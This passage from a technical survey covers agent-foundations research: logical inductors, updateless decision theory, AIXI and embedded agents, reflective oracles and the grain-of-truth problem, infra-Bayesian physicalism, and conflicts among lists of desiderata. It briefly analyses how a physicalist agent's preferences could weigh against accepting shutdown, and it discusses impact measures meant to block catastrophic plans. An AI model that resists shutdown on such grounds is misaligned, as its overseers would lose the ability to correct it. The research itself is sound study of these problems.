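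Vague knowledge of one's own beliefs also isn't enough for good decisions. *Vingean Reflection* reports that Christiano's system falls into a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox, and that it was unclear whether the system overcomes the Löbian obstacle. A comment in *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that reflective oracles, a related tool for agents that reason about one another, fail on the button problem in the same way. Switching from proofs to probabilities therefore doesn't by itself stop an agent from procrastinating.

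### What logical inductors add

Logical inductors, which no efficient trader can exploit, give up some accuracy in return for computability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors approximately meet the introspection condition. If a logical inductor prices a sentence at 37 cents today, it will also price "today's price of that sentence is between 36 and 38 cents" at close to $1. For any efficiently generated sequence of sentences, the error in such prices goes to zero over time.

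"Logical Induction" examines self-referring sentences, such as the series "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", with one sentence for each day. Buyers profit when the price is below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit when the price is above it, because the sentence is then false. The prices therefore converge to 80 cents. They end up so close to it that traders can't profit from whether the price is slightly above or below, because their orders have to vary continuously with the price.

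Under the self-trust results, a logical inductor's price for a sentence today roughly equals the price it expects the sentence to have on a later day. Suppose it expects the later price to be 95 cents or 5 cents with equal probability, for an average of 50 cents. If today's price were 60 cents, a trader could sell one share for 60 cents and pay 50 cents for a contract worth the later price. On the later day, the contract would cover the cost of buying back the share, and the trader would keep 10 cents. A logical inductor's prices can't keep allowing trades like this.

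Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, conditional on its later probability for a claim being above 90%, a logical inductor's current probability for the claim is at least about 90%. The condition "above 90%" must have a blurred edge, with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above the threshold. Without the blur, the theorem would fail for self-referring sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence is below 90%." If that probability turns out to be 90% or more, the sentence is certainly false, so trusting the high probability would be a mistake.

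A logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs comes fairly close to the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof-based agent. The inductor doesn't need to know what it will believe later, and it runs the same algorithm throughout, so its trust doesn't depend on moving to weaker theories. But the trust is approximate and holds only in the limit, so it isn't enough to certify a particular irreversible rewrite. It also covers only beliefs, but to approve a successor's choices, an agent has to compare what would happen if the successor made them with what would happen if it were forced to do something else.

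### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of choices. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The paper's agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

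An example with a fair coin shows why ordinary agents may want to rewrite themselves. If the coin lands heads, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. After heads, an ordinary agent sees only a $10 loss and refuses, so before the toss it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent would already pay, so it has no such reason.

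In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, covering every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the result depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, another equally good policy then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this barely addresses the original problem, because the agent has worked out all its future actions in advance, contrary to condition 2.

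The other version chooses one action at a time, and can have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $3.50 and pressing green is worth $3. It may therefore press red both times, and would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans the two choices together.

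Demski and colleagues prove that the second version doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, under five assumptions. These include fairness, that the agent expects no conflict between its separate choices, and that each self-modification changes its response to just one observation. The agent also knows which decision rule it will follow but not what the rule will recommend, so the theorem meets condition 2 in this respect.

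The fifth assumption is much harder to accept. It requires the agent to expect its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can identify now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own expectations. Christiano's reflection principle could make these probabilities consistent, but the result would then depend on a system that nobody can feasibly run.

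Logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory, though it looks like a natural replacement. An updateless agent relies on its initial judgement about which commitments are good, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that changes its mind by thinking also needs a policy that maps each complete set of beliefs to an action. But at any time a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all those prices is longer than any of the sentences priced.

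Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that deals with the problem of size by also assigning coherent probabilities to these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would then lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. One is that belief in "for every x, F(x)" should carry over to each instance, even an instance too long for the market to have assigned it a probability. They haven't proved the theorem, and they present even their existing results as sketches.

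## Conditions for an agent inside the world it models

An agent that can rewrite its own program runs on a machine that is part of the world the agent is learning about. But the standard theory of ideal learning puts the agent outside the world, and most work on naturalized induction starts from that theory's failures.

### Learning from outside

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that sees one bit per turn and predicts the next. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print bits. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor discards any program whose output disagrees with an observation. Its probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs about to print 1.

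Suppose only three programs matter. One always prints 1 and is 3 bits long, one alternates 1 and 0 and is 4 bits long, and one repeats 1, 1, 0 and is 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Observing two 1s rules out the alternating program. The program that always prints 1 has four times the weight of the other remaining program, so the predictor assigns an 80% probability to another 1.

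The predictor is uncomputable, but Solomonoff proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a program can compute them.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds actions to Solomonoff's predictor. On each turn, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI weights programs as the predictor does, calculates the expected reward of each possible plan, and takes the first action of the best one. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

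### Four conditions

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks what the equivalent theory would be for an agent that its own universe computes. The main requirements come to four conditions:

1. The agent's hypotheses describe a world that contains the agent.
2. That world can change or destroy the agent.
3. The true world is among the hypotheses.
4. The agent can locate itself and its observations in the world.

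AIXI fails condition 2. *Naturalized Induction*, an overview of the topic, mentions the "anvil problem", in which an agent that can't represent its own destruction sees no special danger in dropping an anvil on its computer.

Soares gives a subtler example called the Heating Up game. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or crack the box open and take them all, but cracking it requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward therefore depends on the agent's actions, how much it computes, and what hardware it runs on. AIXI's environments respond only to actions, so none of them can represent this game.

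Soares formalized none of the four conditions. It was unclear what it means for a program to "embed" an algorithm, or whether an agent should score better for building new sensors. Condition 3 is especially awkward because earlier scientists thought physics was Newtonian, and today's physics may also be wrong, so a set of possible worlds based on it might leave out the real one.

Game theorists already had a precise version of condition 3 for players who learn about each other, and later work formalized conditions 1 and 4. There has been less progress on condition 2. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter say that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

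### Worlds too hard for the agent to compute

Conditions 1 and 3 are hard to combine because the world has to do at least as much computing as the agent inside it. Suppose we limit Solomonoff's predictor to short programs that run for at most a million steps per turn. The predictor has to run all of them, so it needs more than a million steps per turn, and so does any world that contains it. Such a world is therefore not among the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor gives its own existence a probability of zero, as Soares points out.

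An agent with unlimited computing power can still be unable to model a world that contains agents like itself. AIXI considers every computable environment, but it is not itself computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is outside the first one's hypotheses. The guarantees about learning don't apply there.

One natural response is to treat the agent's actions as more data. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which uses Solomonoff's method to predict a single sequence of its own actions and observations. Researchers had usually assumed this fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

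Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a trivial environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule. Its probability for the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed margin, so its probability for the whole series of rewards goes to zero. For example, if the probability for the correct reward falls to 90% a hundred times, the probability for the whole series is below 0.003%. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same series never falls below a fixed positive number.

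The failure occurs because some programs stop printing, which makes the predictor's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness but leave the question open.

The negative result also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that causes trouble. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of guarantee, but it doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly.

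### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in an endlessly repeated game who learn about each other by Bayes' theorem. They proved that if each player gives the others' actual strategies a positive starting probability, called a "grain of truth", play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

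The hard part is finding suitable beliefs. Each player needs a class of strategies that the others might be using. The others are also choosing best responses to their beliefs, so the class has to contain those best responses.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class.

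If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the class no longer always contains a Bayesian agent's best response. The agent may now do better by cooperating again after a defection, but no strategy in the class does that unless the opponent cooperates first. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

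In 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar published impossibility theorems for a range of repeated games. They show that no class of strategies meets all of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomizes, the class has a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
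- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

In the game of matching pennies, two deterministic players cannot both predict each other. Each player chooses heads or tails. The first wins $1 if the choices match, and the second wins $1 if they differ. If each could predict the other, the first would always choose to match and the second would always choose to differ, which is impossible.

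Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young added another negative result in 2001, for games whose payoffs have been changed by small random amounts. A rational player randomizes only when two actions are worth exactly the same, and after such a change an exact tie has probability zero. The players therefore don't randomize, so they either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit what they predict.

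### Matching pennies with a reflective oracle

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) presents a way for programs to predict each other. If two programs try to do this by running each other's code, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. The paper instead gives both programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't settle alone.

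The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle avoids paradoxes because its answer is left open when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, as in the reflection principle for an agent's own probabilities. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of the answer. The oracle can answer yes half the time, which makes the probability of outputting 1 exactly one half.

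In matching pennies, each player builds a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected winnings from heads − expected winnings from tails + 1) / 2.

This value is above one half exactly when heads is the better choice, so the player asks the oracle whether it is above one half and plays heads if the answer is yes.

Let p be the probability that the first player plays heads, and q the probability that the second does. The first player wins q on average with heads and 1 − q with tails, so the first player's program outputs 1 with probability q. The second player wins 1 − p with heads and p with tails, so the second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

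- Suppose q is above one half. The oracle must tell the first player yes, so p is 1. The second player's program then never outputs 1, the oracle says no, and q is 0, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose q is below one half. The oracle must tell the first player no, so p is 0. The second player's program then always outputs 1, the oracle says yes, and q is 1, which is also a contradiction.

So q is one half, and a similar argument shows that p is too. Both players toss a fair coin, with all the randomness coming from the oracle, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

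Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Neither agent needs a special theory of players, because each treats the other as an ordinary part of the world.

### A class that contains its own best responders

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a much larger class than the one for the prisoner's dilemma, consisting of every strategy that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle. The class includes all computable strategies. It also includes the best responses to beliefs about the class, because the oracle lets a program compare the values of its actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power,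 which could not be concluded for AIXI.

The class escapes Nachbar's theorem by violating purity. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts from a numbered list of all programs. In round t, a strategy queries the oracle for the action that program t is more likely to take, then takes the opposite action. If program t is deterministic, the strategy contradicts it in that round. Therefore, no deterministic strategy in the class can always choose actions that this strategy might take.

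Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either. The class covers only payoffs that programs can compute, perhaps with the oracle's help, which excludes almost all random changes to the payoffs. The oracle may also arbitrarily assign the missing probability of programs that never produce an output, and this influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one in the limit. At stage k, the program is limited to the first k questions and rounds the oracle's answer probabilities to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and checks that no answer is already wrong. It then tries to extend the surviving answers to stage k + 1.

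An agent based on this oracle is also computable in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown this for AIXI itself, except when its actions only need to be nearly optimal. So allowing for other agents produced an agent that is easier to approximate than AIXI.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. One wrong move may do permanent damage, so a cautious Bayesian agent can avoid experiments forever and never correct a mistaken starting belief. Leike and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each one's strategy is a nearly best response to the others' approaches 1 over time.

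Wyeth and colleagues later supplied a solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where the players know the rules. They say the 2016 paper hadn't fully stated or proved one. All of these results require every player to use the same reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The agents also have unlimited computing power, so the construction shows that the conditions are compatible but not how bounded agents could predict each other.

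### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with the idea behind joint AIXI. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a whole "universe" that describes how both the agent and its surroundings behave, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. The class of hypotheses includes every computable universe, and reflective oracles ensure that it also includes universes with other agents of the same kind. This meets a formal version of conditions 1 and 3.

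Because the agent is uncertain about its own behaviour, it can learn about other agents from its own actions. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the copy will choose as it does, its expected score is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperates. A player who treats the copy's choice as fixed would defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does.

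Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence about the rest of the world, while causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes. Philosophers disagree about which is rational. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential decision theory suits embedded agents. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a preference for simple hypotheses already favours worlds in which agents resemble each other.

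They also prove that such agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is nearly a best response given its own beliefs about how its choices relate to everyone else's. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium in one respect, because those beliefs may be wrong.

The agent still receives its history as a sequence of labelled actions and observations. It doesn't have to work out which atoms make up its camera, so the hardest part of condition 4 remains unmet.

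### Finding the agent among the computations

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that embedded agency is closely related to non-realizability, the problem of learning when the true world isn't among the hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, deals with this by weakening condition 3. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis might fix every second observation at 0 and leave the others unconstrained. A small agent can then have a true hypothesis about a world it could never describe in full.

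Kosoy and Appel use this idea to address condition 4 in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). An agent like AIXI can learn a theory of physics only together with a "bridge rule" that translates the state of the universe into, say, the pixels of the agent's camera. Such rules are complicated, and they make odd hypotheses look simple. For example, "The laws of physics change whenever the camera image goes black" takes only slightly longer to state than the ordinary laws. The agent would therefore have to take seriously the idea that covering its camera could change the laws of physics.

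Each of Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses is a joint belief about the physical world and what every program outputs, with no bridge rules. An operation called the bridge transform then estimates which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from the program would mean a different physical state.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and the agent has no idea which. The agent believes a lamp will be on with probability 0.8 if the output is 1, and 0.3 if the output is 0. The output changes this probability by 0.5, so the bridge transform gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the universe runs the program.

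The agent locates itself by looking for its own source code among the programs that the universe runs. The inputs to that code are the agent's observations. A world can contain zero, one or many copies of the agent, and the agent dies when the universe stops running its code. This gives conditions 1 and 4 a formal meaning, and condition 2 at least a partial one.

The method requires sets of probability distributions, because if the agent has a single probability distribution over the program's outputs, the bridge transform implies that the universe is running more or less every program.

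Kosoy and Appel check that their theory agrees with the older theory in simple cases where the agent is separate from its environment. They had not yet proved that a physicalist agent learns well. They also call their definition of what would happen under a different policy tentative.

### The monotonicity principle

This construction restricts what the agent can want. Under the monotonicity principle, the universe running more programs can never make an outcome worse. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, however miserable that world is. For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad.

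The monotonicity principle follows from the fact that the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed look at the world might reveal the program running on a smaller scale. The agent's beliefs about which programs are running therefore always allow for additional ones. Since the agent judges by the worst case, the loss it applies to any situation is the highest loss among that situation and all those in which additional programs run.

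Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Suppose its designer thinks seeing the red room is worse than not existing, and assigns the losses in the middle column below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Experiences that occur | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 |
| Green room only | 2 | 6 |
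| Red room only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The designer ranked "neither" as the best outcome, but the agent treats it as no better than the red room alone, so that preference has no effect on what the agent does.

People can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, which is the obvious objection to the principle. Kosoy and Appel admit that the principle also weighs against getting a selfish agent to shut down, so a good solution to naturalized induction could make the shutdown problem harder.

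They offer four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

1. People aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so, and a theory of human preferences may need a different kind of agent.
2. Something is wrong with the theory. A cheap repair would remove the extra possibilities that the bridge transform allows. But a finer description of the world would then no longer simply sharpen the agent's beliefs, and they expect this to harm learning.
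3. No agent has experienced its own death before, so a sensible agent always leaves some probability that it will survive in some form. It could then rank apparent death above the worst outcome.
4. The principle is right, and we should accept its odd consequences.

The third response seems weak as an account of human preferences. People who would rather die than suffer endlessly don't usually base that preference on expecting to survive.

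Kosoy and Appel also argue that the principle might do little harm in an AI that has learned its user's preferences. The AI would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but they think things would already have gone badly wrong by then. It could also go wrong by creating several separate worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no reason to. They concede that they may have overlooked other failures.

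The second response treats the principle as a conflict between two desiderata: a more detailed description of the world should only sharpen the agent's beliefs, and an agent should be able to prefer nothing to some kinds of existence. Kosoy and Appel derive the conflict only for their own bridge transform and worst-case rule, so it isn't an impossibility theorem about embedded agents in general. They have since added a note to the post saying there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle.

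## How often the conditions conflicted

Kosoy and Appel's conflict depends on one construction, but several earlier lists contain conflicts that hold for every object in a stated class. The count below doesn't come from a published survey, and classifying the borderline cases differently would change the totals.

The count covers published lists of at least three conditions on one kind of object, such as a prior, an agent or a ranking. A list is included if someone wanted all its conditions to hold at once and someone has since tried to meet them or argued that nothing can. Each list falls under one of the four outcomes from the first section: full list met, part met, conflict only or never formal. A list counts as "part met" only if later researchers have also built on the object that meets some of its conditions, because anyone can turn a conflict into a partial success by dropping a condition.

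Eight cases come from the preceding sections. Four more need some explanation, and two of those turn out to break the rules.

### Impact measures

An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world. With a good one, a cleaning robot would avoid knocking over a vase even if nobody had told it that vases matter. Researchers have written several lists of conditions for such measures, one with sixteen entries. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah picked out three main demands:

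1. Objectivity: the measure doesn't depend on human values.
2. Safety: it rules out every catastrophic plan.
3. Usefulness: the AI can still do useful work.

Designers want the measure to be objective so that it still works if the AI has learned the wrong values. Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are compatible. A measure that forbids everything is objective and safe, and one that permits everything is objective and useful. A measure that forbids exactly the plans people would consider catastrophic is safe and useful, but it isn't objective because it depends on their values. Shah argued that all three are hard to achieve together, but had no proof.

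A strict version is easy to prove. Suppose, as in an example of Shah's, that people care about being unbeaten at board games above everything else. A machine that beats them is a catastrophe, while for people with ordinary values it is a nice achievement. An objective measure has to treat the machine the same in both cases. Every useful task is a catastrophe under some possible set of values, so an objective measure that is safe for all possible values has to forbid all useful work.

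The best reply is that a measure only has to work for values that people really have. One measure penalizes changes in an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Its designer argued that human goals aren't like the board-game example, because people who lose a game can still get most of what they want afterwards, while a real catastrophe takes that ability away. A critic responded that never causing extreme suffering is a more realistic goal that a single failure would ruin.

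AXRP host Daniel Filan asked how deliberately steering a hurricane into a city differs from causing side effects nobody minds, apart from the fact that people care about the city. His guest, Victoria Krakovna, credited Shah with the point and said a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. That is an informed opinion, but nobody has turned it into a theorem about realistic values, so the list belongs under "never formal".

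### Decision rules as voting rules

R. A. Briggs's *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) is about choices that give the agent new evidence. Suppose a reliable predictor hid prizes based on its prediction of the agent's choice. By choosing an option, the agent learns something about where the prizes are, which can change how good every option looks. Briggs imagines one future self for each option, with the beliefs the agent would have after choosing it. These selves vote on the options, and a decision rule works like a voting rule.

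*Tournament Decision Theory* restates Briggs's theorem as a conflict between two conditions on any method of giving each option an overall score:

- Pareto: if at least one future self prefers A to B and none prefers B to A, A scores higher than B.
- Self-sovereignty: whether A scores higher than B depends only on the views of the self who chose A and the self who chose B.

Suppose there are three options, and the future selves rank them as follows.

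| Self who chose | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

The selves who chose A and B both prefer B to A. If the self who chose C agreed, Pareto would require B to score higher than A. But by self-sovereignty, that self's view makes no difference to this comparison, so B must score higher than A anyway. The same argument shows that C must score higher than B, and A higher than C, so no set of scores can meet all three requirements.

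A commenter on *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, a forum post about the paper, wondered whether information about the strength of each preference would remove the problem, as it does for some voting paradoxes. Another correctly replied that it wouldn't, since the argument above lets the scores depend on strength of preference in any way.

Briggs uses the "tickle defense" to narrow the range of cases where the conflict matters. Roughly, an agent who already knows her own inclinations learns little more from her choice, so her future selves usually agree. When they do, all plausible decision rules lead to the same choice.

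*Tournament Decision Theory* compares options in pairs instead of giving each an overall score. To compare X with Y, it adds X's advantage over Y according to the self who chose X to X's advantage over Y according to the self who chose Y. If the total is positive, X beats Y. In one version, the permissible options are the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. In the example, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, so all three are permissible. If C weren't available, only B would be. An extra option can therefore change the verdict on the others, which many people find odd.

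Briggs's theorem has only two conditions, and the main count requires three, so we excluded it. It would qualify if we treated the demand for a single overall ranking as a third condition.

### Population ethics and AI objectives

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about which populations are better than others. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies them to AI systems whose decisions affect who will live and how well. The simplest of the theorems has four conditions, which all hold other things being equal:

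1. Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
2. Inequality aversion: take any well-off population, any lower level of welfare and any level in between. There is a larger population at the lower level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both populations had the level in between.
3. Egalitarian dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
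4. Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.

To see the conflict, suppose the population in condition 1 consists of 1,000 people with a welfare of 100. The numbers are illustrative.

- Raise their welfare to 101 and add a million people with a welfare of 1. By condition 4, the result is at least as good.
- Now give all 1,001,000 people a welfare of 2. If a million is a large enough number for condition 2, this is at least as good again.
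- Raise everyone's welfare to 3. By condition 3, this is better.

So a population of 1,001,000 people with a welfare of 3 is better than a population of 1,000 people with a welfare of 100. But condition 1 implies that the smaller population is at least as good, which is a contradiction.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have objectives that rank every pair of outcomes, and proves two results about how much uncertainty they need. First, if an objective can leave some pairs unranked, it has to leave at least two of the four comparisons in the example open, because any three settle the fourth by transitivity. Second, if an objective gives a probability to each comparison, the four probabilities of error add up to at least 100%, because every complete ranking gets at least one comparison wrong. At least one of these probabilities is therefore 25% or more.

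The usual reply is to reject one of the conditions. Some philosophers reject the first and accept that an enormous number of lives barely worth living can be better than a small number of excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into an AI while people disagree so much. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, since a learned objective that ranks every pair of outcomes must also violate one of the conditions.

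But an agent still has to do something when its objective doesn't rank its options. It could ask a human, do nothing or choose at random, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Thornley's shutdown proposal also gives up completeness, so it raises a similar question. The two uncertainty results measure the conflict without removing it, so this list goes under "conflict only".

### Logical counterfactuals

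An agent that knows its own program may be able to prove that it won't take some action. It then needs a sensible answer to what would happen if it did. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks reasonable. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

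1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own theory can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.
4. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

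Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default action. If the agent instead acts on whatever proof it finds first, its choice depends on the order of the search. Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that action a probability of 0, so it has to divide by zero to work out the action's expected value.

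We can easily say what went wrong here, but Demski and Garrabrant call such counterfactuals an open problem and don't list conditions for a good theory of them. Without an agreed list, we can't include this case in the main count. It may be best to avoid the question, as Oesterheld and colleagues do with agents that learn an option's reward by sometimes choosing it.

### The totals

| Case | Conditions | What happened | Class |
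|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | 17 | Logical induction meets 12, and a proof rules out Gaifman inductivity | Part met |
| Learning from proofs | 5 | Eisenstat's prior meets all five after a change to the evidence | Full list met |
| The 2015 shutdown list | 5 | Conditions 4 and 5 contradict each other on a strict reading | Conflict only |
| Thornley's shutdown list | 3 | Conflict with standard assumptions about preferences, including completeness | Conflict only |
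| Self-knowledge of probabilities | 4 | Exact self-knowledge is impossible, but slightly vague self-knowledge works | Full list met |
| Trust in successors | 4 | Löb's theorem blocks full trust, but a trust parameter works | Full list met |
| Naturalized induction | 4 | Researchers have formalized only parts of the list | Never formal |
| Grain of truth | 4 | Reflective oracles meet everything except purity | Part met |
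| Impact measures | 3 | Shah argued for a conflict without proving one | Never formal |
| Population ethics | 4 | The conditions form a cycle | Conflict only |
| Decision rules as voting rules | 2 | The conditions form a cycle | Not counted (conflict only) |
| Logical counterfactuals | No agreed list | Nothing to prove | Not counted (never formal) |

The main count covers ten lists:

- full list met: 3 of 10;
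- part met: 2 of 10;
- conflict only: 3 of 10;
- never formal: 2 of 10.

If we include the two excluded cases, the totals become 3, 2, 4 and 3 out of 12.

Each of the eight formal lists had at least one version whose conditions were proved to conflict. The three lists in the "full list met" class were fully met only after someone changed a condition.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The self-knowledge list has four conditions only if the three parts of coherence count separately. The 2015 shutdown list is in the "conflict only" class because of a short argument about the word "otherwise", and Soares and colleagues never proved the whole list inconsistent. The grain-of-truth entry uses Nachbar's conditions. Kalai and Lehrer's original condition was weaker, and reflective oracles fully meet it.

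Ten lists are also too few to support a general rate. Even if they were a random sample, 3 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They aren't random, because people chose to write about lists they found interesting. Proofs of a conflict make good papers, so they get recorded more often than failed attempts. Researchers also tend to add conditions when a list is too easy to meet, which makes conflict more likely in the lists that survive.

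### Counting formal versions instead

Researchers have often formalized the same list in several ways, with different results. The next table counts each formal version separately if a proof shows whether any object can meet all its conditions.

| List | Versions in conflict | Versions met |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | 1 | 0 |
| Learning from proofs | 2 | 1 |
| The 2015 shutdown list | 2 | 1 |
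| Thornley's shutdown list | 1 | 0 |
| Self-knowledge of probabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Trust in successors | 1 | 1 |
| Grain of truth | 1 | 0 |
| Population ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 4 |

The conditions now conflict in 12 of the 16 versions, or 75%. But 4 of the 8 lists have at least one version that some object meets, compared with 3 in the main count.

The difference comes from the 2015 shutdown list. The strict reading of "otherwise" produces one conflict, and Nayebi's proposition about single reward functions produces another. On the looser reading, Nayebi's ranked utilities meet all five conditions for a single decision, though they meet condition 4 only by stipulation. Holtman's agent isn't in the table because the formal proofs cover only two of the conditions.

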